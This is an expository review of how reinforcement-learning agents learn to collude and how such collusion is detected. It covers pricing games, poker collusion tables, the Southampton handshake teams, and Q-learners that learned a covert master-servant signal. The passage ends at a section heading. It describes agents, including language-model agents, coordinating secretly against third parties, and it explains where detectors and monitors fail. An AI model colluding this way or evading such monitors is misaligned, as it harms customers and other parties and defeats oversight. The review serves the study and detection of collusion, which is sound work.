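# Learned collusion in deep reinforcement learning and how to detect it

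## What collusion means for agents that learn by reward

Collusion is joint behaviour that benefits the participants at someone else's expense, compared with acting independently. Two firms that both keep their prices high gain at their customers' expense, and two card players who go easy on each other gain at the expense of the others at the table. People usually arrange collusion by talking. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. Programs trained this way can learn to collude even when they have no way to communicate and nobody has asked them to. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) points to examples from price setting, advertising auctions and simulated multi-agent environments.

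Collusion of this sort is *learned*, meaning that it comes only from training on reward. Researchers can also produce collusion on purpose, either by writing the rule themselves, including the signal and the punishment (hand-crafted collusion), or by telling language-model agents in their prompts to collude (instructed collusion). Most detectors come from work on these deliberate kinds, where the experimenter knows in advance what to look for. It is much less certain whether the same detectors pick up learned collusion, and disagreement among researchers about what counts as collusion makes the question harder to settle.

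Lawyers and economists also distinguish explicit collusion, in which firms communicate to reach an agreement, from tacit collusion, in which they arrive at the same prices only by watching and responding to one another. As Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, courts have read the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, as requiring an express agreement. Agents that learn to collude without communicating do so tacitly, so the law may not cover them at all. Some of the usual remedies also suit them poorly. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, include leniency and whistleblowing among the mechanisms people have developed, but a whistleblower has to know about the conspiracy, and in these cases perhaps nobody does.

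### One round, and many rounds

The standard model of the temptation involved is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms each choose a high or a low price, and earn the following profits (the row firm's profit comes first):

| | Other firm prices high | Other firm prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Prices high** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Prices low** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A firm earns more by pricing low whatever the other firm does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the other prices high, and 1 instead of 0 if the other prices low. If the firms meet only once, both price low and earn 1. This is the Nash outcome, in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own action. The firms do best jointly when both price high and earn 3 each. Pricing high is usually called "cooperating" and pricing low "defecting". "Cooperating" sounds misleadingly friendly, since the firms cooperate with each other at their customers'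 expense. Experiments with many possible prices use the same two reference points, called the Nash price and the monopoly price.

Repetition changes the calculation, because a firm can now make its price depend on what the other did before. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight of the next round's profit relative to this round's. At δ = 0 only the present counts; as δ approaches 1 the future counts almost in full. Suppose both firms follow a trigger strategy: price high until someone prices low, then price low for ever. A firm that keeps to it earns

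3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A firm that undercuts takes 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Keeping to the high price is at least as good as undercutting when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Each firm must therefore weight the next round at least half as much as the present one. The threat of punishment is also credible, because once both firms are pricing low, neither can do better by pricing high alone.

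The length of the punishment matters as well. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies a milder policy named Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players did the same thing last round and defects if they did different things. An undercutter facing it gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in the next round (1 instead of 3), after which both players return to the high price. Because the loss comes a round later, it is worth only 2δ, which is less than 2 for any δ below 1, so Pavlov does not deter undercutting with these payoffs. It can sustain cooperation only where the payoff for mutual cooperation is relatively higher, as it is in the experiments by Bertrand and colleagues.

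Sivachandran and Paleja state the general condition, which goes back to the economist Dilip Abreu, that a deviation's one-round gain must not exceed the later loss from punishment. For the trigger strategy above, that is 2 ≤ 2δ / (1 − δ), which again gives δ ≥ 1/2. But the condition establishes only that high prices can hold. Pricing low in every round, whatever happens, is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many patterns in between. Which equilibrium two learning programs reach depends on how they learn.

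### How an agent learns from reward

In each round a reinforcement learner observes a *state*, chooses an *action*, receives a *reward*, and then observes the next state. In the pricing example the action is the price and the reward is the profit. The state can be whatever the designer lets the agent see. Bertrand and colleagues give their players one round of memory, so there are four states, one for each combination of last round's actions. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and the agent is trained to find a policy with a high discounted sum of rewards. The discount factor, usually written γ in reinforcement learning, plays the same role as δ above.

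Q-learning, the method in most of the early studies, keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. The entry Q(s, a) is a running estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. When the agent has taken action a in state s, received reward r and landed in state s′, it revises that single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

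The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracket is the new estimate of the action's value (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old estimate in the table. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this difference that is added to the table entry.

Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.1, and the rival plays the trigger strategy. Suppose also that the agent's table values undercutting, after a round in which both priced high, at 20. The agent undercuts and earns 5. From then on it can earn at most 1 per round forever, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and suppose its table already records that value. The new estimate for undercutting is 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, so the entry falls from 20 to 19.4. If the agent repeats the experience often enough, the entry settles near 14, while the entry for staying high approaches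 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. The rival's punishment has made undercutting the worse action in the agent's table, even though the agent has no concept of a threat.

An agent that always took the best-looking action might never learn what other actions are worth, so learners also *explore*. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the best-looking action most of the time and another one with a small probability ε. Softmax exploration gives every action some probability and favours those with higher estimated values. Experimenters often reduce exploration over time, and at the end they may turn off both learning and exploration, which leaves a frozen policy whose reactions they can examine.

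Two of these design choices, memory and the discount factor γ, determine whether agents can learn to punish. An agent that doesn't remember its rival's last action cannot react to it. With γ = 0, an agent learns only from the current round's profit, so the value it assigns to an action doesn't reflect the rival's later response. Tran and Yu (2026) use such short-sighted learners as a control in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. If the short-sighted learners reach the same high profits as far-sighted ones, fear of retaliation was not the cause.

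A Q-learner facing a fixed environment will, under suitable conditions, converge on the right values. Here the environment contains another learner whose policy keeps changing, so entries in the Q-table that were once accurate may no longer be. There are few general results, and in those that exist the outcome depends heavily on the starting point. Bertrand and colleagues prove that two copies of a Q-learner sharing one table can move from permanent defection to Pavlov, provided that the initial entries are optimistic enough and the payoffs allow Pavlov to hold. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) show that firms starting from a table of zeros may happen to charge only the high price while they are exploring, and then never learn that undercutting pays. They prove that this has a positive probability and give an explicit lower bound. The same argument works for the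 competitive price, so in their model chance during exploration can lead to either outcome.

### Neural networks in place of the table

A table becomes impractical when there are many states, and it stores nearly identical states as unrelated entries. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so what the agent learns about one state carries over to similar ones, which can help or hurt.

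A *deep Q-network* (DQN) estimates the value of each action from the state. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the same target as before, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). To make training more stable, the algorithm trains on random samples of stored past rounds and computes the targets with an older copy of the network, which it updates only occasionally. When several agents are learning, the stored rounds include some played against earlier versions of the opponents.

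*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. The network gives a probability for each action, and after a batch of play the algorithm compares the discounted reward that followed each action with the reward predicted by a separate value estimate. Actions that did better than predicted become more probable, and the others become less probable. "Proximal" refers to a limit on the size of each step. If ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, the training objective does not improve further when an update pushes ρ beyond a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. This limit is meant to prevent one lucky batch from changing the policy drastically.

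*Soft actor-critic* combines the two ideas. One network, the critic, estimates the value of actions, and another, the actor, chooses them, usually from a continuous range such as all prices between two limits. The objective adds to the reward a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the choice of action, which sustains exploration. Because training optimises this random policy, an examiner who switches the randomness off tests a slightly different one.

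Deep networks make collusion harder to detect mainly because an examiner can't read the policy directly. An examiner can check every row of a small table to see how the agent would respond to each price cut, but has to test a network by feeding it situations and observing its responses. A forced price cut may create a situation that rarely came up in training, so the response may be an accident of how the network generalises rather than an established pattern of retaliation.

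### Own reward and shared reward

The agents described so far are independent learners, which means that each maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of its environment. Designers can also train a group on a *shared* reward, where every member receives the group's total or the same team score. If the two firms above each received the sum of both profits, a firm would earn 6 by pricing high and 5 by pricing low when the other prices high, and 5 by pricing high and 2 by pricing low when the other prices low. Neither firm would have a reason to undercut, so neither would need deterring, and a detector that looks for punishment would find none however much the pair overcharged its customers. Agents that share a reward still have to learn to coordinate, but only with independent learners do we have to explain why they don't undercut each other.

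Agents can share a policy without sharing a reward. In self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself, the players use the same table or network, but each copy can still have its own reward, as in Bertrand and colleagues' model. Collusion can also occur within a group that shares a reward. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study teams of language-model agents with a joint objective and look for coalitions that pursue their own goals at the expense of the rest of the team. They measure the damage as regret, the shortfall from the best result that full cooperation would have given.

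### Definitions that disagree

The simplest way to define collusion is by outcome. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level, and quotes the argument for this definition, which is that high prices hurt consumers whichever policy or learning algorithm produced them. The definition is also practical because outcomes are relatively easy to observe.

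Many economists require more than that. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) adopts Joseph Harrington's definition, under which firms collude when their strategies reward each of them for keeping to the high price and punish departures from it. High prices without such a scheme are only a "collusive outcome". The distinction is meant to separate firms that keep prices high because undercutting would lose them money from firms that have not learned that undercutting is profitable. Sivachandran and Paleja combine the two approaches. In their definition, agents collude if both a punishment scheme satisfying Abreu's condition supports their behaviour and a third party does worse than it would at the Nash outcome.

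*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion without reference to prices. Its setting is a partially observable stochastic game, a repeated game in which the situation can change from round to round and each player sees only part of it. The definition, as restated in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), compares two joint policies, π and π′, for a chosen set of at least two colluders and a separate, non-empty set of victims. The policy π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to π if every colluder expects a higher payoff under π′ than under π and every victim expects a lower one. It is *strongly collusive* if, in addition, both π and π′ are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could gain by changing only its own policy. Foxabbott and colleagues leave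 out secrecy and intention because, they argue, the harm is the same without them. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) applies the payoff comparison to language-model agents that accept a secret advantage, checking whether the allied pair gains while the other players lose.

Suppose two firms price high in every round and never react to anything. Each earns 3 instead of the 1 it would earn under competition, and customers pay more. Judged by outcome, this is collusion. It is also weakly collusive relative to both firms pricing low, if customers count as players. It is not collusion by Harrington's definition, because a firm that undercuts is not punished. That firm would earn 5 in that round and in every later round, so the pair is not in equilibrium and is not strongly collusive. Chica and colleagues call this behaviour "naive collusion"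 and prove that it is an equilibrium only if pricing high is already an equilibrium in a single round. The firms in their lock-in result, which never tried undercutting, can end up behaving exactly like this.

One cannot tell from profits whether agents have learned to punish price cuts. Tran and Yu trained small language models to set prices, some against a rival that copied the agent's last price and others against a rival that cheated by undercutting. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair earned profits 96 per cent of the way from the Nash level to the cartel level. When Tran and Yu forced a price cut, an agent trained against the copying rival did not react, while one trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full. However, only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced agents that punish.

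The strong form of Foxabbott and colleagues' definition is not a test for punishment. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a case that looks strongly collusive when the buyer is counted as a player, yet involves no punishment. One seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts to anything, while the other uses an algorithm that learns to best-respond to that distribution. Both then earn a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue, neither can gain by switching to another algorithm, and neither threatens the other. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need widening. Hartline (2026) replies in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* that the outcome is non-competitive but not collusive, since collusion takes at least two complicit parties and the second seller is only doing what any good pricing algorithm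 should. Hartline seems right about blame, but the buyer still faces non-competitive prices, and Hartline himself wants both naive and manipulative sellers regulated.

Rose and colleagues object that the Foxabbott definition needs a payoff for every agent, while language models may have no coherent preferences from which to derive one. They add that roles can change during a game, and that agents which do not communicate are only coordinating. Their own definition requires communication and harmful action, but it counts watching another agent's past actions as communication, so it still includes most cases where agents exchange no messages. The objection about payoffs is weaker for agents trained by reinforcement learning, because someone has specified their reward as a number. Comparing payoffs is therefore a workable test of whether a trained group benefits at another's expense. Showing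 that something holds the group together requires separate evidence about how the agents would react.

### What an observer can see

How much a detector can establish about collusion depends on the data it can access. An outside regulator may see only outcomes, such as average prices or profits, and needs an estimate of the competitive level to compare them with. A marketplace or game operator can record every action in order and test whether one agent's moves depend on another's. But when the threat of punishment keeps agents from deviating, even a full record will rarely contain the moves that would reveal it.

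An observer with access to the frozen policies can create the missing evidence by making one agent deviate and recording how the others respond. Sivachandran and Paleja propose measuring the total variation distance between an agent's choices after the other agent deviates and its choices after the other complies. The distance is 0 if the agent never reacts and 1 if its choices in the two cases never overlap. They prove, for two players and under assumptions about how the policies are structured, that any scheme sustained by punishment must produce a distance above a certain minimum. An observer with the most access can also see a network's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before choosing an action. Rose and colleagues train classifiers on these activations because the messages agents exchange may not reveal collusion.

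Ordinary competition is the most troublesome source of false alarms (type-I errors), which are reports of collusion where there is none. If a rival cuts its price, a firm that cares only about this round's profit will often cut too. In the pricing game that Tran and Yu use, such a firm follows by 0.29 to 0.44 of the rival's cut. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) notes that most fully competitive markets show responses that look like mild punishment. A distance above zero or a correlation between two firms' prices is therefore not enough to show collusion. The response has to exceed what a self-interested competitor would have done anyway, and the deviation has to turn out unprofitable.

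Which alarms count as false also depends on the definition of collusion. Flagging two firms that price high but never react to each other is correct if the concern is harm to customers, but a false alarm if the aim is to find a cartel. The remedies also differ, because there is no threat of retaliation to remove when the algorithms have simply failed to discover undercutting.

A monitor that repeats an ordinary test every round will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. Rose and colleagues describe the standard solution. Each round, the monitor divides the probability of the new observations under collusion by their probability without it, and multiplies the result into a running product. It raises an alarm only when the product passes 1/α, where α is now the tolerated rate of false alarms. For a rate of 5 per cent the threshold is 20, however long the monitor runs. This limit on false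 alarms holds only if the monitor has an accurate model of play without collusion, which is hard to obtain for agents that are still learning and that compete in ways nobody programmed.

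## Poker: detecting partners who were designed to collude

Poker rules forbid players to team up, but poker rooms enforce the ban mostly through player complaints and software that looks for known patterns. This software misses any form of collusion that nobody has described yet. In *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013) tried to identify colluders from the hands they played, without specifying in advance what collusion looks like. Poker suits this approach because each player's winnings are an exact payoff, and whatever one player wins, the others lose.

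Mazrooei and colleagues distinguish collusion from cheating. Cheaters use information or actions that the game forbids, such as telling each other their hidden cards, while colluders make only legal moves but choose them to help a partner. A colluder might raise whenever the partner raises, whatever cards the colluder holds. Opponents must then match two raises instead of one to stay in, so they fold more often and the pair takes more pots. An honest player with a strong hand might make the same raise, so no single move proves collusion.

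### How the collusion table works

The experiment uses a shortened three-player version of Texas Hold'em. Each player receives two hidden cards and bets. Three shared cards then appear face up, and a second round of betting ends the hand. On each turn, a player can fold (give up the hand and the chips already bet), call (match the current bet) or raise by a fixed amount. The player with the best five cards among those who have not folded wins the pot.

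The method starts from a *value function*, which estimates, at any point in a hand, how much each player will have won or lost by the end. To compute it, Mazrooei and colleagues assume that all three players follow a reference strategy for the rest of the hand and calculate each player's expected winnings. The calculation uses everyone's hidden cards, so it suits the operator of an online poker room better than a suspicious opponent.

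Each time a player acts, the estimates change, and the method attributes the change to that player. The effect of player k on player j in one hand is

C(j, k) = sum, over all of k's decisions, of [ V_j after the decision − V_j before it ],

where V_j is the estimate of j's final winnings. The deal counts as a decision by chance.

In this invented hand, Ann and Bob are partners and Carol is not. Each row shows the estimates, in chips, after the event.

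| Event (invented numbers) | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cards dealt | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Ann raises | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Bob raises again with a poor hand | 6 | −5 | −1 |
| Carol folds | 7 | −5 | −2 |
| Bob folds, Ann takes the pot | 8 | −6 | −2 |

Bob's raise moves the estimates by +3 for Ann, −2 for himself and −1 for Carol. His later fold moves them by +1, −1 and 0. Adding the two gives Bob's column in the collusion table, +4, −3 and −1. The other columns follow in the same way:

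| Effect on (invented numbers) | of Ann's decisions | of Bob's decisions | of Carol's decisions | of chance | Final winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | +1 | +4 | +1 | +2 | +8 |
| **Bob** | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| **Carol** | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Each column of effects sums to zero, because the players can only take chips from one another. Each row sums to what the player won, since every player's estimate started at zero. Bob lost the most, but the table shows that his decisions made Ann 4 chips better off.

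Two scores computed from the table rank the pairs. The *total impact* score adds the four cells that describe the pair's effect on itself. It is 1 + 4 + 0 − 3 = 2 for Ann and Bob, 0 for Ann and Carol, and −5 for Bob and Carol. In a three-player game, the score equals what the third player loses through the pair's decisions, because the columns sum to zero.

The *marginal impact* score measures how much better each member of a pair treats the other than it treats outsiders. Ann's decisions cost Carol 1 and Bob nothing, a difference of 1. Bob's decisions gave Ann 4 and cost Carol 1, a difference of 5. Adding the two differences gives Ann and Bob a score of 6. Ann and Carol score 0, and Bob and Carol score −6.

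One hand like this could be a failed bluff. Mazrooei and colleagues therefore average the tables over all the hands that the same three players played, and then average each pair's score over all the third players it met. They use these scores to rank pairs for human investigators to review, but provide no test of whether a particular pair colluded.

### Colluders computed by optimisation

Mazrooei and colleagues had no records of human games with known colluders, so they created computer players. They set each colluder's payoff to its own winnings plus 0.9 times its partner's, then left an algorithm to work out how to play rather than scripting the collusion.

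The algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation, plays the game against itself many times. For every decision, it keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current strategy, and it shifts probability towards the actions with the highest totals. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. This convergence is not guaranteed with three players, but the algorithm still tends to produce strong poker.

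*Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, 2012), the master's thesis behind the paper, shows how a colluding pair's gains changed with the weight each partner gave to the other's winnings. Against one ordinary player, the pair gained about 4 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand at a weight of 0.3, 10 at 0.5 and 59 at 0.9. (The paper gives 53 for 0.9, but in the thesis that is the figure for 0.99.) Raising the weight almost to 1, which amounts to a shared reward, made the pair slightly less successful. Once the outsider had folded, it made little difference to the partners' rewards which of them won, and they acted more or less at random.

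To obtain strong and weak players, Mazrooei and colleagues varied how finely the algorithm could tell hands apart. The strong players distinguished every starting hand and sorted the situations after the shared cards into 3,700 groups. The weak ones had 5 groups before the shared cards and 25 after. At each level there were seven players:

- two colluders, who colluded only when both were at the table
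- an ordinary non-colluder
- a defender, who switched to a counter-strategy when facing the colluding pair
- a "paranoid" player, who always used the counter-strategy
- two "accidental colluders", one of whom always played as if the neighbour on the right were a partner, and the other as if the neighbour on the left were

The accidental colluders represent poor players whose mistakes happen to benefit another player. Fourteen players make 91 possible pairs and 364 possible tables of three, and each table played a million hands.

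Ranking pairs by their combined winnings alone would have identified only the strong colluders. They came first in Mazrooei's ranking, but the weak colluders came eleventh, behind ten pairs made up entirely of strong players.

### Where the true pairs ranked

Mazrooei and colleagues tried two value functions. Version A used the strong non-colluder's strategy as its reference. Version B used a coarser strategy, with 10 groups of hands before the shared cards and 100 after. Neither used any information about how the colluders played.

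| Value function and score | Strong colluders: rank (score) | Weak colluders: rank (score) |
|---|---|---|
| A, total impact | 1st (100.6) | 2nd (38.6) |
| A, marginal impact | 2nd (109.2) | 3rd (45.4) |
| B, total impact | 1st (89.0) | 4th (30.6) |
| B, marginal impact | 2nd (110.7) | 3rd (41.7) |

The strong colluders stand out clearly. The weak colluders also rank near the top, but the next pair, two accidental colluders, scores 37.5 on version A's total impact score, and the margin of error is about 15 units either way, so the method does not separate these two pairs. In all four rankings, the two pairs designed to collude and the same two pairs of accidental colluders take the top four places.

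One of those accidental pairs, the strong and the weak player who always help the neighbour on the right, ranks first on marginal impact under both value functions. It ranks first because marginal impact, with three players, equals total impact plus whatever the two give each other directly. Mazrooei reports this direct help separately. Under version A it is 82.1 units for the accidental pair but only 8.6 for the strong colluders, so nearly all of the colluders' 109.2 comes from losses their decisions imposed on the third player. Ranked by direct help alone, the strong colluders fall to ninth place and the weak ones to seventeenth. At least in this game, good colluders give each other few chips directly, so a detector based on direct help would mostly find bad players.

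The thesis also scores pairs by minimum impact, which measures how much each partner's decisions helped the pair as a whole and takes the lower value, so both partners must contribute for the pair to score highly. The accidental pair just described drops to 78th out of 91 on this score, while the strong colluders stay first and the weak colluders come third. The other accidental pair comes second. It consists of two strong players, one who helps the player on the left and one who helps the player on the right. When each sits on the side the other favours, they help each other exactly as colluders would. Mazrooei and colleagues treat such pairs as suspicious cases that an expert might clear. But if intention is irrelevant, as Foxabbott and colleagues argue, it is not obvious that the expert should clear them.

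The method also worked with less data. With 100,000 hands per table instead of a million, version B still ranked the strong colluders first on both scores, and the weak ones fourth on one and third on the other. Mazrooei and colleagues compare this with professional online players, who often play more than 400,000 hands a year. That comparison understates how much data the method used, because each pair played with twelve different third players, so its score was based on 1.2 million hands.

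### The reference strategy

The collusion table can be used without a list of suspicious patterns or knowledge of any handshake partners use to recognise each other. It also records who gains, whereas a test of mutual information measures only whether one player's moves help to predict another's. However, the table depends heavily on the value function.

Mazrooei first tried a much simpler reference, in which every player calls until the end of the hand. It produced effects of several hundred units for three identical honest players, because every raise or fold departed from the reference's prediction. The computed reference strategy gave effects of at most about 1.5 units for a similar trio. In two test matches with a pair of strong colluders and one honest player, the always-call version gave the highest total impact score to a pair made up of one colluder and the honest player. Only minimum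 impact identified the right pair, and in one match the margin was narrow, at 184.9 to 183.2. Versions A and B agree fairly well with each other, but both references came from the same algorithm as the players, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work with players who reason quite differently.

Another difficulty is that the scores seem not to have detected effective collusion in a second set of weak players, who could tell only good cards from bad. The colluders among them ranked 65th of 91 on total impact and 90th on marginal impact. Mazrooei concludes that they had tried to collude and failed, harming each other in the process, but the winnings in the thesis suggest that collusion halved their losses. This pair lost 19 units a hand when playing together, while the non-colluder and the defender of the same skill lost 39.5 together.

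The mismatch arises because the table compares each player with competent players following the reference strategy, rather than with that player's own independent play. Bad players can therefore gain a good deal from collusion and still look bad. The way the table assigns losses may also contribute. In the invented hand, Carol lost a chip by folding under pressure, and the table records that loss in her column even though Bob's raise prompted the fold.

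### Hand-chosen features

When there is no good value function, one can look for circumstances that usually accompany collusion. Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues (2022) did this in *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* for an online game in which about twenty teams fight until one is left. Players on opposing teams sometimes agreed to leave each other alone and eliminate the others first. Greige and colleagues worked with the game's designers to choose five features for each pair of opponents: how close together they landed at the start, how close their final ranks were, whether they knew each other, how many matches they shared, and how many of those were consecutive.

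They then applied Isolation Forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen features. Unusual pairs take fewer splits to isolate, so the algorithm uses the number of splits to give each pair an anomaly score. In a dataset of 173,603 players over three days, it flagged 288 pairs, and the designers judged 14 of the 20 most anomalous to be probable colluders. In another dataset of 128,342 players over two days, it flagged 56 pairs, and the designers confirmed 16 of the top 20.

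The players were real, which is a clear advantage over the poker experiment. But the designers who judged the results had also helped to choose the features, and they relied mainly on consecutive matches and repeatedly close ranks, which were among those features. The agreement therefore partly reflects their own idea of collusion, and nobody knows how many colluders of other kinds the system missed. Unusual pairs are also not necessarily colluding. In the second dataset, the algorithm flagged some pairs mainly because their final ranks were very far apart. Most of the features would be useless for trained agents, which do not make friends or arrange to join the same match.

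### How realistic the test colluders are

Mazrooei and colleagues know who the colluders are because they built them, and each pair colludes in every hand it plays together, with a fixed weight on each other's winnings. Human partners could collude only in large pots, or occasionally lose to each other to avoid suspicion. A method that detects one kind of colluder may not detect another. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) reports that, in simulations of colluding reviewers, one detection algorithm catches overt coordination in groups of 80 or more but fails on subtler kinds at every group size tested. Detectors for poker-like games could also be tested against better-optimised colluders, since *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (2020) deals with partners who coordinate their strategies before play.

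Unlike the poker colluders, agents that learn to collude from their own rewards are not built to benefit from a partner's winnings. The collusion table could still show the harm to the third player, because it measures effects rather than motives. But it would need a reference strategy from agents that do not collude. If the reference came from the suspects' own training population, the expected play would already include their favours to each other, and the table would show almost nothing.

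## Prisoner's dilemma tournaments: designed and learned recognition signals

The poker colluders knew when their partner was at the table, but partners in an anonymous tournament first have to recognise each other. Without another channel, they can do so only through their moves, using a short sequence of ordinary moves called a handshake. Researchers have designed handshakes for the prisoner's dilemma, and learning programs have also learned one without being given it.

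### The Southampton teams

In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments for computer programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every program played a match against every other, and the highest total score won. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, won both tournaments. An anniversary tournament in 2004 added noise, which sometimes changed a program's intended move, and allowed researchers to enter more than one program.

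A group at the University of Southampton took advantage of the second change by entering four teams of 28 programs, each team built to make one leader win (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*). The programs opened every match with a fixed sequence of seven moves, one sequence for leaders and another for ordinary members. When a member recognised its leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, so in each round the leader earned 5 points and the member nothing. Two members who recognised each other both cooperated. Against programs they did not recognise, members always defected and leaders used a standard strategy, which for the winning leader was tit-for-tat.

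That leader scored 13 per cent more than the best competitor. Slany and Kienreich, who had entered rival teams, give the standings for the league without noise in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Southampton programs took the first three places with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points, and the next program had 100,611. Southampton had supplied 112 of the 223 entries. Later accounts vary. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) counts 60 Southampton entries, and *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) describes a handshake of 5 to 10 moves. The team's own figures seem better to use.

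The handshake's length involves a trade-off. If it is too short, strangers will often play it by accident. If it is too long, it uses up rounds, and noise is more likely to spoil it. Rogers and colleagues express this with two probabilities. With L moves there are 2^L possible sequences, of which the team uses two, so the chance of telling a stranger from a team member, averaged over all choices of sequence, is

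P_d = 1 − 2 / 2^L.

If each move goes wrong with probability γ, the chance that both partners complete their sequences correctly is

P_r = (1 − γ)^(2L).

With one move in ten going wrong, partners using a plain seven-move handshake would recognise each other only 23 per cent of the time, so the team borrowed error-correcting codes from information theory. The 2004 programs spread a four-digit code word over seven moves so that a partner could still work out the word if any one move was wrong. In 2005 the team used fifteen moves, of which three could be wrong.

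| Handshake | Moves | Tells strangers from partners | Partners recognise each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, short | 3 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Plain, longer | 7 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Error-correcting, 2004 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Error-correcting, 2005 | 15 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

In 2005, with entries capped at 20 per institution, the Southampton leader again won the noisy league, this time by 5 per cent.

In a noisy tournament, the programs that give up points for their team's leader need not finish at the bottom of the table, where an organiser could spot them. Rogers and colleagues simulated a leader and four members among 18 standard strategies. The leader averaged 2.57 points a round, the members about 2.29, and the best outsider 2.22. Noise repeatedly triggers retaliation between strategies that rely on reciprocity, but members that have recognised each other cooperate regardless, and they gain more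 from this than they give up to the leader. When Rogers and colleagues eliminated the lowest overall scorer after each round of the tournament, teams of three or more won every time.

### Two Q-learners with one prize

People wrote every part of the Southampton scheme, including the code, the roles and the response to strangers. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) describes one intermediate case. The researchers used evolutionary algorithms to train strategies for a population in which successful players multiply and replace others. Some of these strategies developed handshakes that helped them resist invaders, although nobody had specified a handshake.

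Goodman (2018), in *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels*, studied whether reinforcement learning could produce one. Two Q-learning agents played in a tournament with five standard strategies:

- tit-for-tat
- tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row
- a grudger, which follows the trigger strategy from the pricing example
- a program that always defects
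- a program that always cooperates

Each agent played every other agent once, with the same payoffs as in that example. Agents saw their opponent's earlier moves in the current match but not its identity, and they could not watch other matches or send messages. The winner received a prize equal to the total points of all players, and the losers received nothing. But if either of the two learners won, they split the prize, so they trained on a shared reward.

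The learners could find out how long a match was, so they could beat the standard strategies without any help by defecting in the last round, when opponents could no longer retaliate. Goodman cancelled this advantage by imposing a handicap of three points per opponent.

Each agent had an ordinary Q-table whose states were complete match histories. Earlier researchers had often compressed the history into a few features, but Goodman avoided this because it could have removed moves that agents might use as signals. In a six-round match there are 1,365 histories at which an agent has to choose a move. The two agents took turns updating their tables, each for 300 tournaments while the other's table stayed fixed. By the end, one agent had estimates for 92 per cent of the possible states and the other for 96 per cent.

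The pair learned to win tournaments with matches of more than five rounds, and longer matches made them only slightly less successful. But the prize made training unstable. Once they were winning, they could increase the prize by letting the other players score more, which brought them close to losing. A small change in either policy could then make them lose the tournament.

In every winning pair, one agent became what Goodman calls the master and the other the servant. In the first round of their match, the master defects and the servant cooperates. In the second round, the master cooperates and the servant may do either. From then on, the master defects and the servant cooperates. If the servant also cooperates in the second round, the master gets 28 points from a six-round match and the servant gets 3. The servant defects against outsiders often enough to keep them from winning. Tit-for-tat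 would have won without the learners. The result resembles the Southampton scheme, except that the agents learned the handshake themselves and it takes two moves instead of seven.

### Why the signal was the same in every run

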